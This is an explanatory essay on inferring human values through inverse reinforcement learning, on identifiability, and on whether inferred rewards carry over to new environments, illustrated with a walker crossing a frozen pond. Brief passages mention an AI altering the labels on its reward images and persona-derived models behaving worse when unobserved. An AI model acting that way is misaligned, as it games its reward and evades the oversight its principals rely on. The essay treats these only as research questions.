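# Inferring Human Values from Observed Choices, and Whether World Models Help Them Carry Over to New Situations

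## How values are inferred from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, is trying to achieve from what it does. An observer records the demonstrator's choices and looks for a reward function under which those choices make sense. A reward function assigns each state or action a number for how good it is in itself, apart from its consequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, whereas IRL infers the reward function from the behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications that include predicting taxi routes and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from a pilot's flying.

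Economists have an older version of the idea, called revealed preference. If a shopper buys tea when coffee costs no more, the shopper presumably prefers tea. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate IRL to revealed preference. The main thing IRL adds is time. People take many actions only for what those actions lead to, so an observer has to know or guess what each action leads to.

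### A walk to the shop

Researchers usually write such a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law, a reward and a discount factor. The transition law gives the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward arriving one step later. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the demonstrator reached that state.

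Suppose a walker wants to get from a cottage to a shop on the far side of a frozen pond. It is January and the ice is thick. The walker can cross the ice or go round the pond on a path that forks into two equally good lanes. The trip ends when the walker reaches the shop or falls through the ice.

| State | Action | What happens in January | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | Cross the ice | Shop (probability 0.99) or water (0.01) | 10 for the shop, −10 for the water |
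| Cottage | Take the path | Fork, for certain | 0 |
| Fork | Left lane or right lane | Shop, for certain | 10 |

Let the discount factor, γ, be 0.9. The walker at the cottage needs to know what each action is worth in the long run. Writing Q(s, a) for the long-run value of action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of being in s and choosing well from there on, the two satisfy a pair of equations named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

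Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) among the actions available in s

The averaging uses the transition law. We calculate values backward from the end of the trip. The fork is worth 10 because the shop is one certain step away, so taking the path is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Crossing the ice is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy here crosses the ice.

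By March the ice holds only four times in five. The value of crossing drops to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, while the path is still worth 9, so the best policy is now to go round. The walker wants the same things as in January and behaves differently only because the transition law has changed. The best policy switches when the chance of the ice holding falls below 95%.

### Turning the problem round

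In IRL the observer has the states, the actions and a record of behaviour, usually along with the transition law and the discount factor, and must infer the reward. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) introduced the problem. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to write down. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. Ng and Russell already knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and they gave three algorithms for picking one. Two of these need the whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

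Inferring a reward takes more work than copying the demonstrator, but the reward can still apply when the environment changes. Copying, or behaviour cloning, means learning a direct mapping from states to actions. A copying algorithm trained on the January walker would learn to cross the ice at the cottage, and would keep crossing in March. An algorithm that had learned the reward could put the March transition law into the Bellman equations and take the path. Russell similarly argued, as Arora and Doshi report, that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward still applies.

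Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same case with motorway driving. A car that replays an expert's trajectory will fail, because the traffic is different every time. They called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they attributed this view to reinforcement learning as a whole. They also thought driving was easier to demonstrate than to specify. A driver trades off many things, including following distance, speed, lane changes and pedestrians, and although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL as a more generalisable alternative to behaviour cloning, but warns that the problem is ill-posed.

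Abbeel and Ng's result is narrower than their motive. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected discounted sum of the features it encounters. The policy's expected total reward is then w · μ(π). If a learner finds a policy whose feature vector is within a distance ε of the expert's, the two policies differ in expected reward by at most ε, for any true weight vector of length at most 1. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, although Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

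But μ(π) depends on the transition law. On the pond, matching the January walker's features means crossing the ice as often as the walker did, which is no help in March. The guarantee covers imitation only in the environment where the demonstrations took place, but the reason for wanting a reward was to handle a change of environment. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish between using IRL to imitate a person, where a wrong reward is acceptable if it helps, and using it to learn the person's preferences, where a wrong reward is not acceptable.

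### Three models of choice

To infer reward from behaviour, an observer has to assume a rule for how reward produces behaviour. This rule is called the behaviour model, and most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms use one of three.

The simplest assumption is that the demonstrator chooses optimally, taking only actions with the largest Q(s, a). Even one person walking on the path in January would then contradict the reward in the table. Real people make mistakes, so an observer who assumes optimal choice will soon find that no sensible reward fits what people do.

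Boltzmann choice allows for mistakes by making the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / [ sum over all actions b of exp(β Q(s, b)) ]

The demonstrator can choose any action but is more likely to choose better ones. The number β sets how strong this tendency is. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best one.

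The third model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into the goal. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α times the entropy of the policy at each step, where α sets how much randomness is worth. The solution looks like Boltzmann choice, but with "soft" values in place of the ordinary ones:

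soft Q(s, a) = average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ soft V(s′) ]

soft V(s) = α ln [ sum over a of exp(soft Q(s, a) / α) ]

π(a | s) = exp( [ soft Q(s, a) − soft V(s) ] / α )

The difference lies in how the demonstrator looks ahead. Under Boltzmann choice the values in the formula assume perfect play from the next step on. Under maximum causal entropy they allow for continued randomness, so a state with several good options is worth more than a state with one. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of limited rationality, using a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections to miss. On the pond, the fork has two good lanes and its soft value (with α = 1) is 10.69 instead of 10. That makes the path more attractive:

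| Behaviour model | Crosses the ice in January | Crosses the ice in March |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 69% | 5% |
| Maximum causal entropy, α = 1 | 54% | 3% |

An observer who sees 69 of 100 January walkers, all with the same tastes, cross the ice and knows that the shop is worth 10 can infer x, the reward for falling in. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two Q values, so ln(69/31) = 0.80 = (9.9 + 0.01x) − 9, and x is −10, the correct value. If only 64 had crossed, the estimate would have been about −32, because January walkers hardly ever fall in and their choices therefore carry little information about how much they would mind. If the observer had instead assumed maximum causal entropy, the same 69 crossings would give x ≈ +52, which would imply that the walkers enjoy falling into freezing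 water, and a planner with that reward would send them across in March.

None of the three models describes people well, since human errors are often systematic and not just noise. Maximum causal entropy became popular partly because it scales. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the basic algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward weights, computes the soft policy for that guess, and compares the features this policy collects with the features in the demonstrations. It then raises the weights on features that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does, lowers the others, and repeats. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the same as choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Each round involves planning, which in this basic form needs a transition law.

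Maximum entropy IRL, an earlier method, scores whole trajectories by the exponential of their reward. It agrees with the causal version when transitions are deterministic, but can differ when they are random. Gleave and Toyer show what happens if one extends it to random transitions by multiplying in their probabilities. Their example is a small problem much like the pond, with a long safe route and a risky shortcut. The extended model can give a very rewarding trajectory a high score even if the demonstrator could not count on it happening, as if the demonstrator could choose how chance events turn out. On the March pond, this formula gives the successful crossing a probability of 52%, whereas the causal version predicts that 3% of walkers set out across the ice at all.

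### Reward and value

The fork in the path has no reward, but the walker is glad to reach it because it is worth 10 for what comes next. The equations separate R from V, but in ordinary speech both are "what someone values", so they are easy to confuse. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that IRL research often confuses them. In its example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and an observer might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding to her. But what she wants is to avoid the flu, and the vaccination has instrumental value, which means it is valuable because of what it is expected to bring about. The mistake does little harm if the observer is only predicting whether Miriam will get her next jab. It matters if she turns out to be immune already, because the vaccination would then be worth almost nothing to her.

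De Font-Reaulx goes further and holds that, strictly speaking, IRL recovers total values, not rewards. That seems too strong, because an algorithm can put the reward on staying healthy if the MDP includes catching the flu as a state and the transition law includes the vaccine's effect on the chance of catching it. But the algorithm cannot tell from the vaccination alone whether the reward belongs on staying healthy or on the vaccination itself.

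### Two things called a world model

So far the walkers have known how likely the ice is to hold. Suppose instead that 100 visitors arrive in March, after the thaw has begun, still believing that the ice holds 99 times in 100. With Boltzmann choice, 69 of them cross, as in January. The true figure is now 80%. An observer who assumes that the visitors know this will solve (8 + 0.2x) − 9 = 0.80 and conclude that falling in is worth +9 to them, nearly as much as reaching the shop. If the observer uses the visitors' belief of 99% instead, the answer is −10, as before.

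An environment model predicts what really happens after an action, while a belief model represents what the demonstrator thinks will happen. The observer needs the belief model to interpret the visitors' choices and the environment model to get them to the shop dry. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) argues that actions that look poor in the real world may be near-optimal in the world as the person imagines it. Most IRL algorithms assume that the real and imagined worlds are the same, so they learn the wrong reward when the two differ.

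Researchers use the phrase "world model" for both belief models and environment models. De Font-Reaulx uses it for the causal relations that Miriam believes in. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) uses "world" model first for the expert's model of how the environment behaves and, a sentence later, for an estimate of the world from limited data. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, though in reinforcement learning the term usually means a learned transition model and a reward predictor, which together form an environment model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) draws a different distinction, between models for understanding the present situation and models for predicting the future. A belief model could serve either purpose.

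Some methods estimate an expert's beliefs and reward together. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the expert's decisions depend on an unknown reward and an internal model of the environment's transitions, and the observer estimates both. A parameter, λ, sets how accurate the observer assumes the expert's internal model to be. A high λ pulls the estimate of that model towards the recorded transitions, which suits an expert who knows the environment well, such as a walker who tested the ice that morning.

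## Stating which new situations the inferred values must cover

The March thaw is only one kind of new situation, and a reward that carries over to one kind may fail in another. So the first step, before collecting any data, is to write down how the setting where someone will use the reward will differ from the one where the demonstrator acted. Five kinds of difference matter, listed roughly from easy to hard: a new starting state, a changed transition law, a changed discount factor, an outcome the demonstrator never had a chance to react to, and a change in the concepts that describe the world.

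### Familiar outcomes in new circumstances

A new starting state is the mildest of these. Suppose an observer has watched January walkers set out from the cottage and now has to guide someone who starts at the fork. The ice, the lanes and the walkers' tastes are the same as before. If the observer knows what the walkers would do in every state, even plain copying works. But records are seldom that complete. Walkers who always cross the ice never reach the fork, so if one lane there is muddy, the record contains no choice between the muddy lane and the dry one. An observer who treats the reward as a weighted sum of features can fill this gap as long as the walkers reacted to mud somewhere else.

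The January-to-March problem is a change in the transition law. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give the natural test of success, which is that the best policy for the inferred reward should agree with the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward under the new law. An inferred reward can easily fail this test. For example, an observer might conclude that crossing the ice earns a walker 9.8 whether the walker gets wet or stays dry, while reaching the shop by a lane earns 10. In January, crossing is worth 9.8 under both this reward and the true one, so the January choices give no evidence against the observer's conclusion. In March, a planner with the true reward takes the path, but a planner with the inferred reward walks onto the melting ice.

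The two planners act differently only when the chance of the ice holding drops below 95%. Either reward would work for ice between 96% and 99% safe, so the problem statement should include the size of the expected change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that one demonstrator can be enough for small changes in the transition law, but for arbitrary changes they require at least two demonstrators acting under sufficiently different laws. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for a reward that transfers to any transition law and choose where to collect demonstrations accordingly.

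Skalse and Abate also consider an observer who wants to use the reward with a discount factor different from the demonstrator's. An adviser helping an impatient client plan for retirement wants to do this, learning what the client enjoys but planning with more patience than the client has. On the pond, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of the path from 9 to 9.9. This is more than the 9.8 for crossing, so a patient walker goes round even in January.

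Suppose the observer misplaces the reward, assigning 9 to reaching the fork and nothing to walking down either lane. With γ at 0.9, the path is still worth 9 and the lanes are still equally good, so all three behaviour models predict the same choices as before. But the path stays at 9 when γ rises, and a patient planner with this reward crosses the ice. Moving reward between time steps in this way is a form of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that if a behaviour model's predictions don't change under potential shaping, the rewards inferred with it are not guaranteed to transfer to a new discount factor.

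All three rewards below fit the January walkers perfectly. The entries show what a planner would do with each.

| Reward | January, starting at the fork | January, γ = 0.9 | March, γ = 0.9 | January, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Either lane | Ice | Path | Path |
| 9.8 for crossing, wet or dry | Either lane | Ice | Ice | Path |
| 9 for the fork, 0 for the lanes | Either lane | Ice | Path | Ice |

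Watching walkers in March as well would show that the wet-or-dry reward is wrong, but it would not rule out the reward that puts the credit at the fork, which predicts the right choices in both months. This is a reason to rank a changed discount factor as harder than a changed transition law, at least for an observer who can only respond by watching the same people in more places.

### Outcomes nobody has reacted to

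So far, every outcome that matters has affected choices the observer saw, including falling through the ice, which was a risk on every crossing. But suppose a farmer puts a bull in the field that both lanes cross. The observer can add a state for meeting the bull and estimate how likely that is, but no walker has ever made a choice that depended on it, so the record contains no information about its reward. Arora and Doshi thought it likely that a learned reward "simply needs to be extended" to new states. That is reasonable if the new states are made of features whose weights the observer already knows. Meeting the bull involves a feature whose weight is unknown, and the recorded choices can't supply it.

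De Font-Reaulx presented this difficulty as the value generalisation problem at a 2023 workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and posted the full paper in 2025. In the paper's example, De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but no observer could have learned this from watching, because there has never been one there to run away from.

Formally, a value is an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. People can therefore have values concerning things they have never thought about. The numbers are total values, not rewards. Let V be all of a person's values, S the subset they can communicate, and V′ an AI's estimate of V. The estimate V′ can agree with V on everything in S and still be wrong about any outcome outside it.

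De Font-Reaulx separates the problem of predicting someone's values in new situations from the more familiar problem that behaviour is ambiguous. With good evidence about a shopper's tastes and beliefs, an observer could work out why he took a can of anchovies off a shelf, but still not know what he would think of a technology that nobody has invented yet.

If people valued things strictly in proportion to pleasure and pain, an observer could work out the missing values from that rule. Human values look much messier. De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, freedom of speech, Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger, which have no obvious common denominator. (The paper goes on to argue that the mess is partly an illusion, because an observer can derive many values from others through the person's beliefs about cause and effect.)

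One way to fill in the missing values is to predict them statistically from what similar people want. De Font-Reaulx accepts that this works for music, where Spotify can recommend bands a listener has never heard, but doubts that it would work for everything people care about, because many values depend on context. High earners may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, but much of what matters to a person arises in circumstances that hardly anyone else has shared, and learning about such cases from correlations would take enormous amounts of data. Outcomes that have never happened to anyone, such as a new kind of catastrophe, have no precedents to learn from.

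The objection about context is the more convincing of the two. A scorpion in the bedroom would be new to de Font-Reaulx but not to everybody, and a predictor with records from Arizona would probably guess right. Even an unprecedented catastrophe would have familiar elements, such as hunger and death, and a statistical method could predict from those. It would have more trouble with how the elements combine, because people's judgement of one thing often depends on what else is happening.

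De Font-Reaulx also argues that the problem grows with the number of outcomes an AI can affect. Software that picks the next song only has to be right about people's preferences among songs. A system more capable than humans would also have to be right about their preferences among far-fetched catastrophes, where statistical methods have the least data. An AI that can switch ten independent features of the world on or off can produce 1,024 outcomes, and one that can switch thirty can produce more than a billion. Thirty numbers would cover every case if each feature had a fixed worth regardless of the others, but they aren't enough when a feature's worth depends on context.

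The paper assumes, for simplicity, that the AI's goal is to maximise V′. This makes errors in V′ more harmful, because a maximiser picks the outcomes with the highest V′ scores, and some of those scores are high only because V′ is wrong. An observer who cannot learn more about a person's values can still reduce the problem by limiting what the planner can bring about. For example, if the planner can only choose between the ice and the path, V′ does not need to cover scorpions.

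### When the concepts change

In the cases above, the observer knows what the reward is for. Suppose now that a van starts delivering groceries to the cottage. The table of rewards lists 10 for the shop, but the walkers may have gone there for milk or for a chat with the shopkeeper. They got both on every trip so far, so the observer can't tell which one the 10 is for. The van is as good as the shop if the 10 is for the milk, but worth nothing if it is for the chat.

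De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an extreme form of this problem. A designer may specify an agent's goal in terms of the states and objects in the agent's model of its environment (its ontology). If the agent later replaces this ontology with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent has to resolve this "ontological crisis" before it can make plans. De Blanc wrote about artificial agents, but an observer faces the same problem after revising the model in which an inferred reward is defined.

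AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the broader term "model splintering". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he explained it as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built a goal or reward function. "Concept extrapolation" means extending the old concept past the point where it breaks down. Armstrong places these changes on a continuum, from questions with one trivial answer, such as whether a repainted car is still a car, to changes of ontology where it is unclear what to do.

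How hard a case is depends partly on how many successors the old concept has. The concept of energy before relativity has one clear successor, energy after relativity. The everyday idea of hot and cold has at least two, the temperature that physics measures and the feeling of warmth, which is studied separately. An observer who infers that someone likes "a warm room" would need to know which of the two the person cares about.

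Armstrong's main example for AI has the same structure as the milk and the chat. An AI earns reward for images labelled "happy" or "sad". In its training images, every smiling face has the word "happy" written across it, and every unsmiling face has "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the text, so it can produce an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it. Nothing in its training indicates whether such an image deserves a reward. Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the expression and the text no longer match, and to generate several interpretations of what its reward might mean.

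A world model can help to find the candidates. Armstrong uses images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, where both are zeros or both are ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could just as well use any of hundreds of smaller ones, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If new unlabelled images show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If they instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the useful candidates change. The unlabelled images show which features can vary separately, but not which of them the labeller had in mind. In the same way, the observer at the pond might learn from a good environment model that milk and conversation can arrive separately. The observer would still have to see who goes to the shop after the van has been to learn which of them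 the walkers wanted.

Armstrong also believes, but has not proved, that a practical model of the world makes sensible candidates fairly easy to find. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, "make more videos like these" fits the data best. The hypothesis that the videos are about real people, who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, should fit less well, but far better than anything about share prices or Jupiter's moons. If so, after the first candidate is ruled out, the best remaining one would be close to what the trainers meant.

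In a later series of forum posts, Armstrong calls extending values in this way "value generalisation", a phrase de Font-Reaulx uses for the narrower problem of unseen outcomes. In the second half of the series' "theory of change", dated 31 August 2026, Armstrong argues that extending values is strictly harder than extending empirical concepts (*Value generalisation Theory of Change*, 2026). Armstrong points out that scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard vitalism, the doctrine that living things run on a special force, because they were free to drop whatever had stopped being useful. But an AI instructed to avoid human suffering must not drop "suffering" because a new model predicts events well without it. It has to work out what suffering amounts to in the new model. An AI with unlimited observation and computing power could get the empirical concepts right, but extending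 a value involves moral choices that observation alone does not settle.

Armstrong concludes that work on extending values will help AIs extend their empirical concepts, but that work on extending empirical concepts is unlikely to help them extend values. The second claim seems too strong. In the digits experiment, knowledge about the images narrowed down the candidates, and knowledge about delivery vans would do the same at the cottage. But empirical knowledge alone is not enough to choose among the candidates that remain.

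People do seem to make such choices, sometimes well. Armstrong's favourite example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the signatories of the Declaration of Independence did not intend. The example is encouraging, but the people who now judge the extension a success hold values that it helped to form.

Armstrong splits the practical task into three stages. An AI must recognise that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that bears on values, work out which features should guide its decision, and then reach a decision and revise it in response to criticism and outside feedback. Even the first stage is hard to test. If all the wolves in a set of training photographs stand on snow, a classifier may learn to label any picture with a light background a wolf. A model trained on enough wolves and dogs would pass a test on such pictures, but only because they were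 no longer new to it. A claim that values carry over to new situations must therefore describe the training data as well as the situations.

### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Armstrong doubts that current language models can generalise to truly novel situations as people do, or that similar models will learn to, but the argument for working on value generalisation does not depend on this. A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that language models absorb human psychology from the vast amount of human writing they learn from, so their values should carry over to about as wide a range of situations as people's own. The reader added that a model would be unsure, as people would be, about something no society has dealt with before.

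In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. If the characters come from human writing, it is plausible that their values extend to new situations in roughly human ways.

Armstrong's post answers part of this. An AI can know which action people would consider best and still not take it. Its ability to generalise human values is of no use unless someone can build the result into its goals. In IRL, a programmer does this directly by giving the inferred reward to a planner as its objective, which is why de Font-Reaulx can assume that the AI maximises V′. A language model's knowledge of what people want is part of what it has learned about the world, and that knowledge need not control what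 the model does.

But the reader's claim was about motives as well as knowledge. The reader argued that people evolved to care about being known as reliable partners, and that characters modelled on people inherit this concern, along with the human habit of behaving less well when nobody is watching. The distinction between knowing and pursuing does not refute this. The disagreement is about how much of the inherited motivation survives later training, and the reader conceded that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can damage it.

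*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but still expects it to fail for artificial superintelligence (ASI). If developers use reinforcement learning to make a human-like character far more capable than any human, the network has to extrapolate how such a character would behave. People who think hard about their own values extend them by a different process, with different biases. The two processes could give the same results in every situation anyone has met and still diverge later, in the part of V outside S.

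## What observed choices leave undetermined

By watching more January walkers, an observer could never distinguish between the true reward, the wet-or-dry reward, and the one that puts the credit at the fork. Researchers call the set of all rewards that explain the observed behaviour equally well the feasible set. For one demonstrator in one environment, an observer can work out this set exactly.

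### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, did this for a demonstrator who maximises causal entropy. They assume that the observer already knows the transition law T, the discount factor γ and the demonstrator's policy π, which has to give every action some chance. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes π the demonstrator's policy and v(s) the soft value of each state:

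r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and λ is the entropy weight, written as α in the soft Bellman equations.

Only the first term comes from watching the demonstrator. The logarithm is zero for an action the demonstrator always takes and becomes more negative as the action gets rarer, so this term measures how far each action's value falls short of the value of the present state. The second term is the value of that state, which is the same for every action available there and so cannot affect the choice. The third term subtracts the discounted value the demonstrator expects one step later, which leaves the reward for the action itself.

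The formula rearranges the soft policy equation and, surprisingly, works for any v. This is because a demonstrator with this reward must have soft values equal to v. At the state where the difference (soft values minus v) is smallest, it is at least γ times an average of the differences at the next states, and so at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest difference cannot be negative. By the same reasoning, the largest difference cannot be positive, so the difference is zero at every state.

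An observer can also use the theorem to count how much of the reward remains undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s). In a grid of 100 cells with five possible moves, the reward has 500 numbers and a perfectly known policy supplies 400, so 100 remain free. One of these is harmless, because changing it only adds the same amount to every reward.

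At the pond, the trip ends at the shop or in the water, so v is zero in both places, while v(cottage) and v(fork) are free to vary. With λ = 1, the January walkers cross the ice 54% of the time, and every row below fits that behaviour exactly. The reward for crossing is an average over reaching the shop and falling in.

| v(cottage) | v(fork) | Reward for crossing | Reward for taking the path | Reward for either lane |
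|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.41 | 10.69 | 9.8 | 0 | 10 |
| 10.41 | 0.69 | 9.8 | 9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.69 |

The top row shows the true reward, and the middle row places the reward at the fork. In the bottom row, every action is slightly unpleasant and no state has any value, so the walkers have no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the long-run value Q, because choices reveal differences in Q but not how Q divides into the immediate reward and the value of what comes next.

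An observer can get from one row to another by potential shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The demonstrator gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so after discounting the two cancel. Over a whole trip, only the potential of the starting state is left, and no choice can change that. For example, giving the fork a potential of 10 adds 9 to the reward for taking the path and subtracts 10 from the reward for each lane, which turns the top row into the middle one. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under any transition law.

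### Rewards that depend on where an action leads

Cao and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state and the action. They point out that letting it also depend on the next state adds nothing in a fixed environment, since only its average over next states matters. But two rewards with the same average in one environment can have different averages once the transition probabilities change. Skalse and Abate therefore keep the next state in the reward, which exposes a second ambiguity they call S′-redistribution. Two rewards differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state and action, they have the same average over next states under the transition law.

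Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal chance, and the alternative to it is worth 4. Three possible rewards for B and C are:

| Reward for B | Reward for C | Value of the action at equal chances | Value if it always leads to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At equal chances the action is worth 5 under all of them, so an optimal demonstrator always takes it, and a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time. If the action always leads to B, a demonstrator with rewards (10, 0) or (5, 5) should still take it, but one with rewards (0, 10) should switch to the alternative. An observer cannot tell from the choices made at equal chances which of these rewards the demonstrator has.

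The wet-or-dry reward at the pond arises in the same way, because its average for crossing equals the true average as long as the ice holds 99 times in 100. Redistribution also allows any reward for a next state that never occurs. For example, before the farmer owned his bull, meeting a bull could have had any reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that, under Boltzmann choice and under maximum causal entropy, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when some combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Optimal choices leave much more undetermined, because an observer can pick any new state values and lower the rewards for untaken actions without limit, provided the same actions stay best. Even a reward that is zero everywhere fits any optimal demonstrator, because it makes every action optimal.

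If the environment and the discount factor stay the same, all the rewards consistent with the behavior of a Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator rank every policy in the same order, so a planner can use any of them. Under the same conditions, an observer of an optimal demonstrator learns which policies are best if the demonstrator shows every optimal action, but usually cannot rank the rest. For example, if an optimal walker always takes the left lane, the right lane may be just as good or much worse.

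Economists have long known that people may choose differently when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, in which he argued that a change in government policy alters the decision rules people follow.

### How a small change can do unlimited damage

Skalse and Abate derive results about transfer from the two ambiguities (their Theorems 52 to 55). Theorem 52 applies to any behaviour model whose predictions do not change under redistribution, which includes all three common ones. If the new transition law differs from the old one for even one action in one state, the model cannot distinguish some pair of rewards that have different best policies under the new law.

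Theorem 53 gives a stronger result using the STARC distance, which runs from 0 for rewards that rank policies identically to 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. For any demonstrator policy, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance under the new law is arbitrarily close to 1. Theorems 54 and 55 give the same two results for a changed discount factor, with shaping in place of redistribution. They require only that the action affects what happens next in at least one state.

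In the theorems, these errors arise even when the observer has unlimited observations and a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses. The theorems do assume that the reward can depend on the next state and can be any size.

The size of the change in probabilities matters because the proof needs larger rewards when the change is smaller. Suppose the chance of B rises from 50% to 51%, and let b and c be the rewards for B and C. To fit the old behaviour, the rewards must satisfy 0.5b + 0.5c = 5. A counterexample can add a second equation, 0.51b + 0.49c = 0, which makes the action worthless under the new law. The solution is b = −245 and c = 255. The same method works for any target value and any change in the probabilities, however small. If the chance of B rises only to 50.1%, b has to be −2,495 and c has to be 2,505.

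A reward can also fit the observed choices but predict the wrong ones when the discount factor changes. Suppose a reward gives −900 for reaching the fork and 1,010 for walking down either lane. With γ at 0.9, the path is worth −900 + 909 = 9, as before, so this reward fits the January walkers' choices. With γ at 0.901, the path is worth 10.01, more than the 9.8 for crossing the ice. Under the true reward, the path would be worth only 9.01, and crossing would still be best.

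When the transition law changes a lot, ordinary rewards are enough to cause a reversal. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land directly right, up and right, or down and right, and the other directions work similarly. They give two rewards that both average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On a grid that isn't slippery, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. For example, a reward of −1 for a step directly right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right would average 1 on the slippery grid but give −1 for going right on the grid that isn't slippery.

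### What a limit on the reward achieves

The theorems describe the worst reward in the feasible set, which may not be the one an algorithm returns or a person has. Few people who are indifferent between a coin toss over B and C and a sure 5 would value B at −245 and C at 255. If the observer knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, then b must be between 0 and 10. Raising the chance of B from 50% to 51% then leaves the action worth between 4.9 and 5.1, and it remains the better choice until the chance of B rises above 60% or falls below 40%. With a bound, a small change in the environment causes only a small error in the action's value. Any guarantee for nearby environments that relies on a single demonstrator, such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's, therefore needs some limit on the rewards.

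Observed choices don't determine the bound, so the observer has to get it from another source. A bound that is too tight does the most harm with rare disasters. For example, if B is fatal, −245 may understate how bad it is.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, no two different rewards have the same average, so redistribution is impossible and Theorems 52 and 53 no longer apply. Skalse and Abate warn that this works only if the true reward has the restricted form. In the pond example it doesn't, so an observer who insisted on a reward for crossing itself would remove the ambiguity but settle on the wet-or-dry reward, which is wrong.

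Even where the restriction is correct, some ambiguity remains. Shaping usually produces a reward that depends on the next state, but redistribution can then average out that dependence and return the reward to the permitted form. Combining the two gives the family that Cao and colleagues describe. The last term in that family uses the old transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels under new ones.

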